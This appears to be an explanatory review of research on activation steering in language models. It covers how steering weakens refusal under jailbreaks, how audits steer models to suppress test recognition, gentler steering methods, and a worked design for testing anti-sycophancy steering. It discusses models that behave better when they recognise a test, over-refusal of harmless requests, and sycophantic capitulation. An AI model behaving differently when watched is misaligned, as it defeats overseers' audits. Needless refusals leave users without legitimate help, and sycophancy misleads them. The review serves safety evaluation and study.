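They steered four models to answer more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, using five methods with 256 training examples each. In the main experiments, every method also had some protection for justified refusals. Four methods had harmful requests paired with refusals in their training data. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, removes some or all of the steering direction's overlap with a direction for justified refusals.

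For the jailbreak test, the researchers combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts, for a total of 2,500 attacks. Another model, Llama Guard 2, scored how harmful the answers were. The table shows each score before and after steering by adding a difference of averages.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbroken requests |
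|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All 20 combinations of method and model lowered safety on jailbroken requests, by 5 to 30 points. Llama 8B lost 19 to 30 points from a starting score of 55%, which Goyal and Daumé report as relative losses of 35% to 55%.

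Most methods left knowledge, arithmetic and fluency roughly unchanged. The exception was a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, which lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points. A developer who ran only standard tests would have noticed that drop.

Some of the contrast between plain and jailbroken requests may be a ceiling effect. A model that handles 97% of plain requests safely can lose a good deal of its caution before the score falls much. We can make a fairer comparison if we treat the scores as shares of safe answers and convert them to odds:

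- In Llama 8B, steering divided the odds of a safe answer by 2.4 on plain requests and by 3.3 on jailbroken ones.
- In Llama 3B, it divided them by 2.8 and 3.4.
- In Qwen 7B, it divided them by 1.2 and 1.9.
- In Gemma 2B, it doubled the odds on plain requests but cut them almost in half on jailbroken ones.

In the two Llama models, steering may therefore have weakened refusal in general, and the jailbreak test may have been better at detecting it. A ceiling effect can't explain the result in Gemma, where the two scores moved in opposite directions. Either way, a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the damage.

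The method for choosing the steering strength may also have contributed. The researchers picked the strength that best separated harmless requests from plain harmful ones on validation data. This protects refusal of plain harmful requests but not of jailbroken ones. Raj similarly found some losses in abilities that the selection procedure had not tested.

Explicitly protecting justified refusals made surprisingly little difference. Without the extra refusal examples, losses on jailbroken requests ranged from 9 to 32 points. Losses were still 9 to 25 points with partial orthogonalisation, which is meant to preserve justified refusals.

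Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the models' activations. They plotted activations for several kinds of request along the two main directions of variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer apparently harmless requests would then also make it more willing to answer harmful requests that use a jailbreak prompt. The plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

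### Trusting the wrong passage

In their second test case, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the models learned in training. In one example, the question is who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The correct answer is Arkansas, but the passage has been edited to say Duke, so the steered model should answer Duke.

Steering raised agreement with the edited passage, as intended, by 17 to 22 points in Llama 8B and by 21 to 27 points in Qwen 7B. With no passage in the prompt, the models answered about as accurately as before.

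The researchers then supplied a passage on a related topic that did not answer the question, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996. The model should ignore this passage and answer from memory. Accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% in Llama 8B, and from 25% to between 1% and 8% in Qwen 7B.

This result is less surprising than the jailbreak result, because a vector that makes a model rely on the passage may not distinguish between relevant and irrelevant passages. Whether the effect is off-target depends on how the target is defined. The vector worked as intended if the target is "rely on the passage", but had a serious off-target effect if the target is "rely on the passage only when it answers the question". A developer whose product searches for documents needs the narrower definition, because searches often return irrelevant text.

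### Steering ordinary traits can change refusal

Developers might expect safety problems from steering refusal, but not from steering a trait such as openness. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering such traits affects safety in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits including sycophancy, openness, hallucination, self-awareness, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights, then measured how often the steered models complied with 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

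Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the success rate of harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. Exceptions included a rise from 4% to 42% when the researchers steered Qwen 14B towards self-awareness. With a jailbreak, the changes were often larger than 30 points. Across all the experiments, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models comply more, which makes intuitive sense. But steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them comply less. The last result should worry developers, who would want to steer the other way. If the effect reverses with the sign of the vector, reducing that prejudice would make the model easier to jailbreak.

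A lower success rate for harmful requests isn't always an improvement. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered that rate in Qwen models, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector made refusals of both kinds of request less common. These vectors seem to change how readily the model refuses in general, largely regardless of whether a refusal is justified.

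Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the overlap between each vector and the refusal direction. For each vector, they calculated how much the success rate changed per unit of steering strength:

slope = (success rate at strength 1.5 − success rate at strength −1.5) / 3

For one of the two jailbreak templates, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these slopes in five of the six models. In Qwen 7B, a vector whose cosine was 0.1 lower raised the success rate by about 12.5 points more per unit of strength. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship.

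This is strong evidence that overlap is a useful warning sign for these vectors, but it comes from only about nine vectors per model, judging by the reported p-values. Li and colleagues also present this template as the one with the clearest effect.

Li and colleagues report that larger Qwen models were more sensitive to overlap. That trend may partly reflect differences in dose, like the one Wu and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues added the raw difference vectors without scaling them to the activations.

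### Removing the overlap removes little of the effect

If the overlap causes the change in refusal, removing it should prevent the change. Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, then steered with what remained. In models with more than 3 billion parameters, this typically reduced the average change in the success rate by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, for instance, the average change under one jailbreak template fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

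This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap accounts for nearly all of the effect. A cosine can predict an effect very well even if the overlapping component is not its main cause. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction may also share other features, and those features may cause most of the effect.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. A single direction may capture only part of what the model uses to refuse, so the vector still overlaps with the rest. Alternatively, later layers may turn the remaining vector into something that affects refusal, even though it was perpendicular to the refusal direction where the researchers added it. Both explanations fit earlier evidence. Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions, and Hahm and colleagues found that a link between two behaviours remained after they removed the overlap between the behaviours' vectors.

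There is also some evidence that the standard refusal direction is the wrong one to remove. A 2026 workshop abstract on the Munich Center for Machine Learning's website describes a method that searches for a better direction and restores safety with little loss of the intended effect.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) reported that even random or benign steering can weaken refusal. Overlap between directions also can't easily explain the effect of random vectors, because they are almost perpendicular to any given direction. Developers therefore can't assume that a vector is safe just because its purpose is unrelated to safety.

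### Why two studies disagree about overlap

Li and colleagues found that cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts changes in safety, while Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B.

The most important difference is probably in what the studies measured. Li and colleagues measured compliance with clearly harmful requests, mostly under attack. Ong and colleagues averaged their refusal scores over six sets of prompts. Only one set consisted of borderline harmful requests, and the other five gave the model little reason to refuse.

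Averaging over all these prompts can hide a large change. If steering lowered the refusal score by 0.6 points on the borderline prompts and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.1, which is about the smallest effect the study could detect. Some of the borderline prompts were harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so a lower refusal score on them could be an improvement.

The two studies also used different vectors. Li and colleagues used a small number that fell into two groups, one aligned with the refusal direction and one opposed to it, which makes a correlation easier to find. Ong and colleagues tested about 50 directions for each model, many of them for style, such as giving examples. If most of these had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, other influences on refusal could easily have hidden the effect of overlap.

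Steering strength may matter too. Ong and colleagues limited each direction to strengths that kept the text fluent, whereas Li and colleagues used the same set of multipliers for every vector. The two groups also may not have used equivalent refusal directions. Li and colleagues chose theirs from several candidates by testing which one controlled refusal best.

None of these explanations has been tested directly. A good test would be to steer Qwen2.5-7B with each of the directions that Ong and colleagues built for it, at a matched dose, and measure compliance with the harmful requests that Li and colleagues used. If cosine similarity predicted compliance but not the average refusal score, the choice of outcome measure would explain the disagreement. If it predicted neither, the choice of vectors would be the more likely cause.

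The studies disagree less about what developers should do. Developers have reason to distrust a vector that clearly opposes the refusal direction, at least in the models Li and colleagues tested. But a cosine near zero is not evidence that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues conclude this because they found no correlation, and Li and colleagues' removal experiment supports it, since most of the effect on harmful requests remained after they reduced the cosine to zero.

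### Steering in developers' audits

Developers also use steering to look for problems in a model before releasing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Starting with its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has used steering to suppress this recognition, and has compared the results with those of steering with random vectors. In an audit, an off-target effect wouldn't harm users directly, but it could lead the auditors to the wrong conclusion about the model.

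Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering, in 3% with random vectors, and in 8% when auditors steer it to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. General disturbance probably accounts for only a small part of the increase to 8%, because random vectors raise the rate by only one percentage point. This check is necessary because random vectors can weaken refusal on their own.

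The comparison doesn't show why the rest of the increase occurred. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, or the vector may have directly made it less cautious. The second could easily happen if the auditors built the vector by contrasting tests with ordinary conversations. Safety tests often contain harmful requests, so the vector might represent harmfulness as well as testing, and subtracting it would then weaken refusal. Random vectors can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they represent neither testing nor harmfulness.

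A vector for an unrelated concept, matched on KL divergence, would be a stricter control than a random vector. The auditors could also apply the original vector to realistic tasks that the model shows no sign of recognising as tests. If the model behaved well because it recognised the obvious tests, suppressing that recognition should change its behaviour in those tests but have little effect in the realistic tasks. If misbehaviour rises equally in both, the vector is probably causing it in some other way. The auditors should also measure how often the model refuses plain and jailbroken requests, since a drop in refusals would suggest that the vector directly reduces caution.

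If steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is just as hard to interpret. A model that still misbehaves in only 2% of tests may behave well whether or not it recognises them, or the steering may have failed to suppress recognition. If the model stops mentioning tests, that doesn't show that the steering worked, because a model can detect something without reporting it, as in the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

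As a positive control, auditors could train a copy of the model to misbehave except when it recognises a test, then check whether the steering exposes the misbehaviour. If it doesn't, a clean result on the real model is very weak evidence that the model behaves well outside tests.

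## Steering methods designed to change less

Researchers have tried to reduce the side effects of steering by choosing a less damaging change to the activation, steering only some tokens, editing fewer parts of the model, or steering during training instead of afterwards. They usually test fluency and general knowledge, but in the experiments on safety steering, these often barely changed even when other safety behaviours did. A method can therefore pass the usual tests without reducing the side effects that matter most for safety. Researchers also mostly compare these methods with other kinds of steering rather than with prompting, which no steering method clearly beat in SteerScope.

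### Choosing the least damaging step

Many changes to an activation shift its component along a steering direction d by the same amount, because adding a vector perpendicular to d doesn't change that component. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that disturbs other features least.

Let δ be the change to the activation. The reading along another feature f then changes by fᵀδ, the dot product of f and δ. Averaging the square of this change over all the other features gives

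expected damage = E[(fᵀδ)²] = δᵀΣδ, where Σ = E[ffᵀ]

The matrix Σ describes which directions the features tend to lie along. If d has length 1, plain steering uses δ = cd to raise the reading along d by c. To find the least damaging change with the same effect, we minimise δᵀΣδ subject to dᵀδ = c. At the minimum, the gradient of the damage, 2Σδ, must be parallel to d, so δ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹d. The condition dᵀδ = c determines which multiple:

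δ = cΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

For example, suppose d = (1, 0) and Σ has variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Plain steering adds c(1, 0), and the expected damage is c². The formula gives c(1, −0.8), and the expected damage is c²(1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36c². The second step has the same effect on the target with 64% less expected damage.

However, the optimal step changes features less only on average, and it can change some of them more than plain steering does. For example, 90% of the features could point along (1, 1) and 10% along (1, −1), which gives exactly this Σ. Plain steering changes every reading by c, while the optimal step changes the common features by only 0.2c but the rare ones by 1.8c. If resistance to jailbreaks depends on one of the rare features, the optimal step disturbs that feature almost twice as much as plain steering does.

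Nguyen and colleagues also require that steering not change the activation's length. They scale h and d to length 1 and look for a new activation of length 1 with a chosen cosine to d. In three dimensions, the allowed points form a circle of latitude around d. The formula above no longer applies, so their method, COAST, starts from a simple rotation of h towards d and then moves along the allowed points to reduce the damage. They prove that this process reaches the best point if the steps are small enough and continue indefinitely, but they take only one step in their experiments.

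The simple rotation, known as Slerp, is the best choice if features are spread evenly in all directions, so comparing COAST with Slerp shows how much Σ contributes. The researchers steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six short tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging over many steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
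|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

Σ made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues report a much larger advantage over plain addition, up to 20% in accuracy at the same level of compliance, but most of that must come from what COAST and Slerp have in common. Both preserve the activation's length and set a separate target cosine for each token, by multiplying the size of its current cosine with d by a number between −1 and 1. A token with a cosine of 0.3 can end up anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, and a token with a cosine near zero hardly changes, whereas plain addition shifts every token equally. COAST therefore never increases the size of a token's cosine with d, whether positive or negative, so the results may not apply to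 steering that has to introduce a behaviour.

The researchers also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their damage score and accuracy on each of the six tests in Qwen 14B. This is weaker evidence for Σ than it seems. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with steering strength would show a similar correlation.

The main weakness is that the true Σ can't be calculated without a list of the model's features, which nobody has. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it by averaging hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text. This gives the most weight to directions that are often or strongly active, so a feature that matters only during a jailbreak would get very little weight. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing text to suit the application, so a safety team could use jailbreaks and borderline requests. But the team would have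 to know in advance which behaviours to protect. Even a good Σ also describes only the layer where it is measured. When Bhandari and colleagues made personality directions perpendicular, steering one trait still changed the others.

These experiments don't show whether COAST protects related safety behaviours. The steering was meant to make the models less safe, and the researchers measured side effects only with perplexity and the six tests. TruthfulQA is the closest of these to a safety test, and COAST and Slerp differed on it by less than half a point in every model.

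### Steering only when a classifier detects the behaviour

Ordinary steering changes every token, including those in answers that had nothing wrong with them. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the steering strength by a number g between 0 and 1, calculated separately for each token and layer. For a fixed vector, this gives

h' = h + gαv, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵀh + b)))

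The gate g is the output of a logistic regression, a simple classifier with weights θ and a constant b. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the classifier to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. g should be near 1 when the activation resembles activations from toxic text, and near 0 otherwise. If the classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, g stays around 0.5 and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

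The gate allows stronger steering for the same loss of general ability. The researchers compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. Without steering, toxicity was 25.5% in a small Qwen model, 29.4% in Qwen 7B and 18.5% in Gemma 2B. A difference-of-averages vector lowered it to 13.7%, 14.2% and 4.5%, and adding the gate lowered it further to 8.6%, 9.8% and 3.5%. The vector with the gate also beat three other conditional methods in all three models.

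Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions are easy tests for a gated method because the gate should stay closed on such text. Testing on them shows little about what the vector does when the gate opens, which happens on toxic or harmful prompts, where refusal and related safety behaviours matter most.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Ordinary steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into computer code, while gated steering let the story continue normally. But on a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, one gated version produced nonsense about the monkey living in a text file. The gate limited the damage to the relevant prompt but did not prevent it. This is a single example, and the gated version used twice the overall strength.

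A gate can also stay closed when it should open. Goyal and Daumé's plot suggests that jailbroken requests resemble harmless ones in a model's activations, so a gate trained on plain harmful requests might miss many of them. A gate doesn't guarantee that other safety behaviours are unaffected either, since the worst case in SteeringSafety came from a method that steered selectively.

### Steering only tokens on the dishonest side

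Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a classifier's boundary to decide which tokens to steer and how far to steer them. Each of their training scenarios assigns the model a role and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asks about the mistake. The system prompt tells the model to be honest in one version and to deflect in the other.

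A logistic regression trained on 50 such scenarios gives an honesty direction v and a boundary m. The researchers leave a token alone if its reading ρ = v·h is above m, and they tried two ways of changing the others. Target projection sets each of their readings to the same value s, well inside the honest range. Mirror projection adds 2α(m − ρ) to the reading, which reflects it across the boundary when α = 1. Here is an example with m = 2 and s = 5.

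| Reading before steering | After target projection | After mirror projection (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| −3 | 5 | 7 |

The methods differ most for tokens just below the boundary, which target projection moves a long way and mirror projection hardly moves. This difference mattered in Llama 3.3 70B, where tokens from ordinary questions lie near or just below the honesty boundary. On AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, the model with mirror projection won about 42% of comparisons against the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss. It won only about 9% with target projection, and about the same with ordinary steering of every token. Target projection did not have this problem in Qwen3.6-27B.

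Mirror projection improved honesty nearly as much as ordinary steering did. It raised Llama's score on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 75.5%, compared with 77.1% for ordinary steering and 81.2% for target projection. In multi-turn conversations, mirror projection caused the least repetition and ordinary steering the most. These results are the best evidence that selective steering can preserve general abilities in a large model.

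There is little evidence on how honesty steering affects other safety behaviours. In a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice, it also reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with target projection and 20.8% with mirror projection. This side effect is beneficial, but it doesn't show what would happen in a model that was already behaving well. Herbster and colleagues did not test whether honesty steering changes refusal or sycophancy, and they cite the side effects found in SteeringSafety as a limitation.

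One of their successes could also count as an off-target effect. In a version of the game Among Us, two players have to deceive the rest. When the researchers steered these two towards honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. The steering worked if the goal was to stop the model from deceiving anyone, but if the goal was only to stop it from deceiving users, the model also lost the ability to play a legitimate role in a game.

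### Editing fewer dimensions

Another approach edits only the parts of the model that produce the target behaviour. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, train a steering vector together with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that sets some of the vector's entries to zero. They train both on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a penalty that encourages zeros.

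They report that the masked vectors keep 97% to 100% of the unmasked vectors' effectiveness with 10% to 30% of the dimensions. Both figures look optimistic. On a scale from 1 to 4, the masked vectors gave a power-seeking score of about 2.87, which is 98% of the unmasked vector's 2.94. But the unsteered score was probably about 2, since weak steering gave 1.79 in one direction and 2.16 in the other. Measured as an increase over the unsteered score, the masked vectors kept about 93% of the effect. The masks also seem to have set fewer dimensions to zero than intended. For the power-seeking vector, the researchers aimed for 70%, 80% and 90% zeros but got 66% to 68%. For hallucination and jailbreaks, they report 55% to 57%.

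Their main evidence that the mask finds the right dimensions is that 94.3% of the change in the next layer's activations fell within the 26.7% of dimensions it kept. We would expect a similar result from almost any mask, because the residual stream carries the added vector into the next layer in the same dimensions.

Steering can change a feature even when some dimensions are left unchanged, because a feature usually involves many dimensions. In the two-feature example, adding v = (0.6, 0.8) raises the target reading by 1 and the reading along f = (0, 1) by 0.8. If a mask keeps only the second entry, the vector becomes (0, 0.8), which raises the target reading by only 0.64 but still raises the reading along f by 0.8, so the side effect is now larger than the intended effect. Keeping only the first entry would have removed the side effect. A mask can therefore help or hurt, depending on which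 dimensions it keeps.

Doan and colleagues argue that masking reduces off-target effects, but they did not measure general ability or any behaviour other than the target. They also steered models to resist harmful requests, as a separate target. Attacks succeeded about 2% of the time with the masked vectors and never with the unmasked one. However, they also scored unrelated answers as successful defences, and they did not test whether the model still answered harmless requests.

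### Editing fewer attention heads

The attention part of each layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose which heads to steer by testing how much each one contributes to the target behaviour:

1. They write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and collect the model's answer to each.
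2. They run the model on the prose prompt, but replace the output of one head with its output from the verse prompt.
3. They measure how strongly the model now favours the verse answer over the prose answer, using the difference between the log probabilities of the two complete answers.
4. They repeat this for every head, rank the heads, and steer only those at the top.

They tested refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. In eight of the nine combinations, they found a setting that steered at most 5% of the heads and succeeded on at least 80% of prompts. An answer counted as a success only if it fully showed the target behaviour and was fluent and relevant. Averaged over all settings, the success rate was 40% with heads chosen this way, 34% with heads chosen by linear probes, and 27% with random heads.

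These results come from the 50 prompts per task that the researchers also used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new data sets, success rates fell to 10–30% for sycophancy and 40–80% for refusal. The original sycophancy task may also have been too easy, because steering a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time.

Steering fewer heads did not reliably reduce side effects. The methods that found the smallest sets of effective heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU. Steering every head at low strength often worked about as well, with little loss. One likely reason is that a few heads need stronger steering to produce the same effect, which pushes their outputs further from normal. However, steering every head sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. The number of edited parts is therefore a poor measure of specificity, and researchers should compare the side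 effects of methods at strengths that change the target behavior equally.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered two safety behaviours but didn't test how steering one affected the other. Their refusal task also rewarded the model for hesitating over harmless requests, which most developers would consider a fault.

### Steering during training

The last approach, preventative steering, removes the vector before anyone uses the model. It builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 as directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers can subtract these vectors while the model runs, as in ordinary steering. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the preventative method, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on data that would otherwise teach it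 that trait.

Adding the unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of it the weights learn. Suppose the training data push the model towards a reading of 5 along the sycophancy direction. If the vector already supplies 3, the weights only have to supply 2. When the researcher removes the vector after training, the reading is 2 instead of 5, and the model runs without any edit to its activations.

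Chen and Arditi recommended this method in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Tang and colleagues tested whether it also preserved refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach either hallucination or sycophancy, steering during training at strengths from 0 to 3. The table compares models trained without steering to models trained at strength 3. The trait score runs from 0 to 100 and was between 89 and 100 without steering. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests.

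| Trait in the training data | Model | Trait score at strength 3 | HarmBench requests answered, without steering → at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6 | 61% → 22% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3 | 72% → 4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0 | 91% → 6% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9 | 8% → 12% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |

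The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal occurred at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96. Measures of general knowledge and fluency did not reveal this effect, since MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths and the text remained coherent.

In this case, the side effect made the models safer. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal, and the steering may have prevented some of that damage. The sycophancy results are less reassuring because they varied by test. In Qwen 14B, the share of HarmBench requests answered did not change, the score on a second test of harmful requests fell from 67% to 61% (lower is better), and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. In every model, results on at least two of the three tests moved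 in opposite directions.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. We also can't tell from the audit whether preventative steering has fewer side effects than ordinary steering, because Tang and colleagues applied ordinary steering only to the original models, which had not learned the traits, and didn't measure its effect on refusal. Preventative steering also has a practical disadvantage, because its effects are in the weights and an operator can't switch them off.

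Changing several traits at once poses a further problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that they undermined each other only when steering could readily change both traits. Traits that a model already showed by default were more stable. The traits developers most want to steer are probably ones that steering can readily change, so testing each vector separately would not be enough.

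Tang and colleagues did not include a control direction, so their results don't show that the improvement in refusal came from what the hallucination vector represents. Any vector of similar size might have changed what the model learned from the harmful data. Repeating the fine-tuning with random vectors and with vectors built from scrambled labels would test this, though each control would need a new training run.

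## A worked test of a safety intervention

Suppose a developer wants to steer a chat model against sycophancy before releasing it. The test below, including its tolerances and results, is invented for illustration, but most of its parts address problems that researchers have met in real experiments.

### The claim

The developer writes the claim first: "On new questions, steering at a fixed strength reduces how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, by at least 10 percentage points. Steering changes each of ten other measures by less than a stated tolerance."

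The claim "steering reduces sycophancy" would be too vague, because a model that never changes its answer would also satisfy it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophancy, and the reverse as desirable correction.

The developer also needs to define "give up." Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two small models on trivia questions that the models had answered correctly. The Qwen model switched to a wrong answer in 42% of cases and the Llama model in 43%. But the Llama model dropped its answer without offering another in a further 8.2% of cases, and the Qwen model in 1.4%. The developer counts both switching and dropping an answer as giving up, but reports them separately because steering might turn one into the other without reducing the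 total.

Steering can also change the model's first answer, so the steered and unsteered models may get different questions right. To keep the comparison fair, the developer gives both models the same correct first answer and measures only how they respond to the objection.

### Data splits and stopping rules

The developer divides the questions into four sets: one for building the direction, one for choosing the layer and strength, one for the final test, and one held in reserve for checking unexpected results. All versions of a question go into the same set.

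Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in the activations that predicts whether a model will give in. In a pilot with 52 examples from 13 questions, their direction ranked a case of giving in above a case of holding firm 81% of the time. On questions they had not used to build it, the figure fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The split between tuning and test questions also has to stay the same across runs. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models against sycophancy and separated tuning questions from test questions within each run. But they chose the steering strength by combining the runs, and 12% to 15% of the test questions also appeared in another run's tuning set.

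Three stopping rules prevent the developer from trying again until something passes:

- If no strength reaches the 10-point gain within all the tolerances on the tuning data, the developer stops and reports that the direction has no usable range.
- The final test runs once, with the planned number of prompts. The developer can't add more because a result was close.
- Any change to the direction, layer or strength after the final test requires new test questions.

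Aamir and Bin Adil followed a rule of this kind. They had decided in advance to test a direction causally only if it reached 70% on held-out questions. The best scores were 58% and 55%, so they did not run the causal test. Their method scored 100% on a positive control, a direction for whether the prompt contained an objection at all, so it could detect a strong signal.

### What to measure

| Measure | Test | Tolerance |
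|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are right | The user states a true fact and asks if the model agrees | 3 points |
| Accepting correction | The model has made an error, and the user explains it | 3 points |
| Warmth | People rate replies to upset users from 1 to 5 | 0.2 |
| Complying with harmful requests | Plain requests | 1 point |
| Complying with jailbroken requests | Harmful requests inside several kinds of jailbreak | 2 points |
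| Refusing harmless requests | Requests that only sound dangerous | 2 points |
| Stated uncertainty | Share of wrong answers that the model presents as uncertain | 3 points |
| General ability | Knowledge questions and written mathematics | 2 points |
| Long conversations | Share of conversations still coherent and relevant after 20 turns | 3 points |
| Tasks with tools | Share of tasks completed | 3 points |

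The first two measures check whether the model has merely become more contrary. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered a Llama model and asked it about both sides of 25 topics. On topics such as cats and dogs, the unsteered model agreed with either opinion about 93% of the time. Steering cut this agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round", by 14% to 20%, depending on the calculation. A test using only false statements would have missed this second drop, because the model already agreed with fewer than 6% of those.

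Even the large drop on matters of taste is not clearly an improvement, because a model that rejects both "cats are better" and "dogs are better" is no more honest than one that accepts both.

Warmth is at risk because agreeableness and sycophancy tend to go together. Kelkar and colleagues cite a study of personas in which the two correlated at up to 0.87. Stated uncertainty matters because a model could hold its ground more often by sounding certain about everything, including its mistakes.

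The test measures harmful compliance separately on plain and jailbroken requests because Goyal and Daumé found that steering did much more damage on jailbroken ones. It also measures needless refusals because Li and colleagues found that steering towards sycophancy generally made models comply more, so steering away from it may make them refuse more.

The developer also repeats the sycophancy test in long conversations and in tasks with tools. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models both directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a model. One scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Much of this may be due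 to format, since the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. Either way, sycophancy scores from direct chat poorly predicted scores inside the scaffold.

The wording of the objection also matters. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, "Are you sure?" made the Qwen model switch more often than an emotional appeal did (50% against 38%), but made the Llama model switch less often (38% against 52%). A developer who tests with only one kind of objection could easily choose the one that makes the model switch least often.

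### Choosing tolerances

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) suggest choosing a tolerance by asking what size of effect would change a practical decision. For harmful requests, a tolerance of 1 percentage point allows up to 10,000 extra harmful answers per million requests. If the unsteered model complies with 2% of them, this tolerance allows the rate to rise by half, to 3%. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller tolerance.

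Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, proposes that psychologists who have no practical basis for a tolerance use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This is a bad rule for safety tests because a developer who collected less data would get a wider tolerance.

### A prompt that asks for the same change

The developer also tests the unsteered model with an added instruction: "Do not change your answer just because the user disagrees. Change it if they give a good reason." If the instruction works as well as steering and has smaller side effects, there is little reason to steer.

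The prompt should get as much tuning as the steering. If the developer tried nine steering strengths, they should also try nine versions of the prompt, using the same tuning questions and tolerances. The final test then compares steering with the best prompt question by question. Comparing only whether each one passed isn't enough, because two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of a tolerance.

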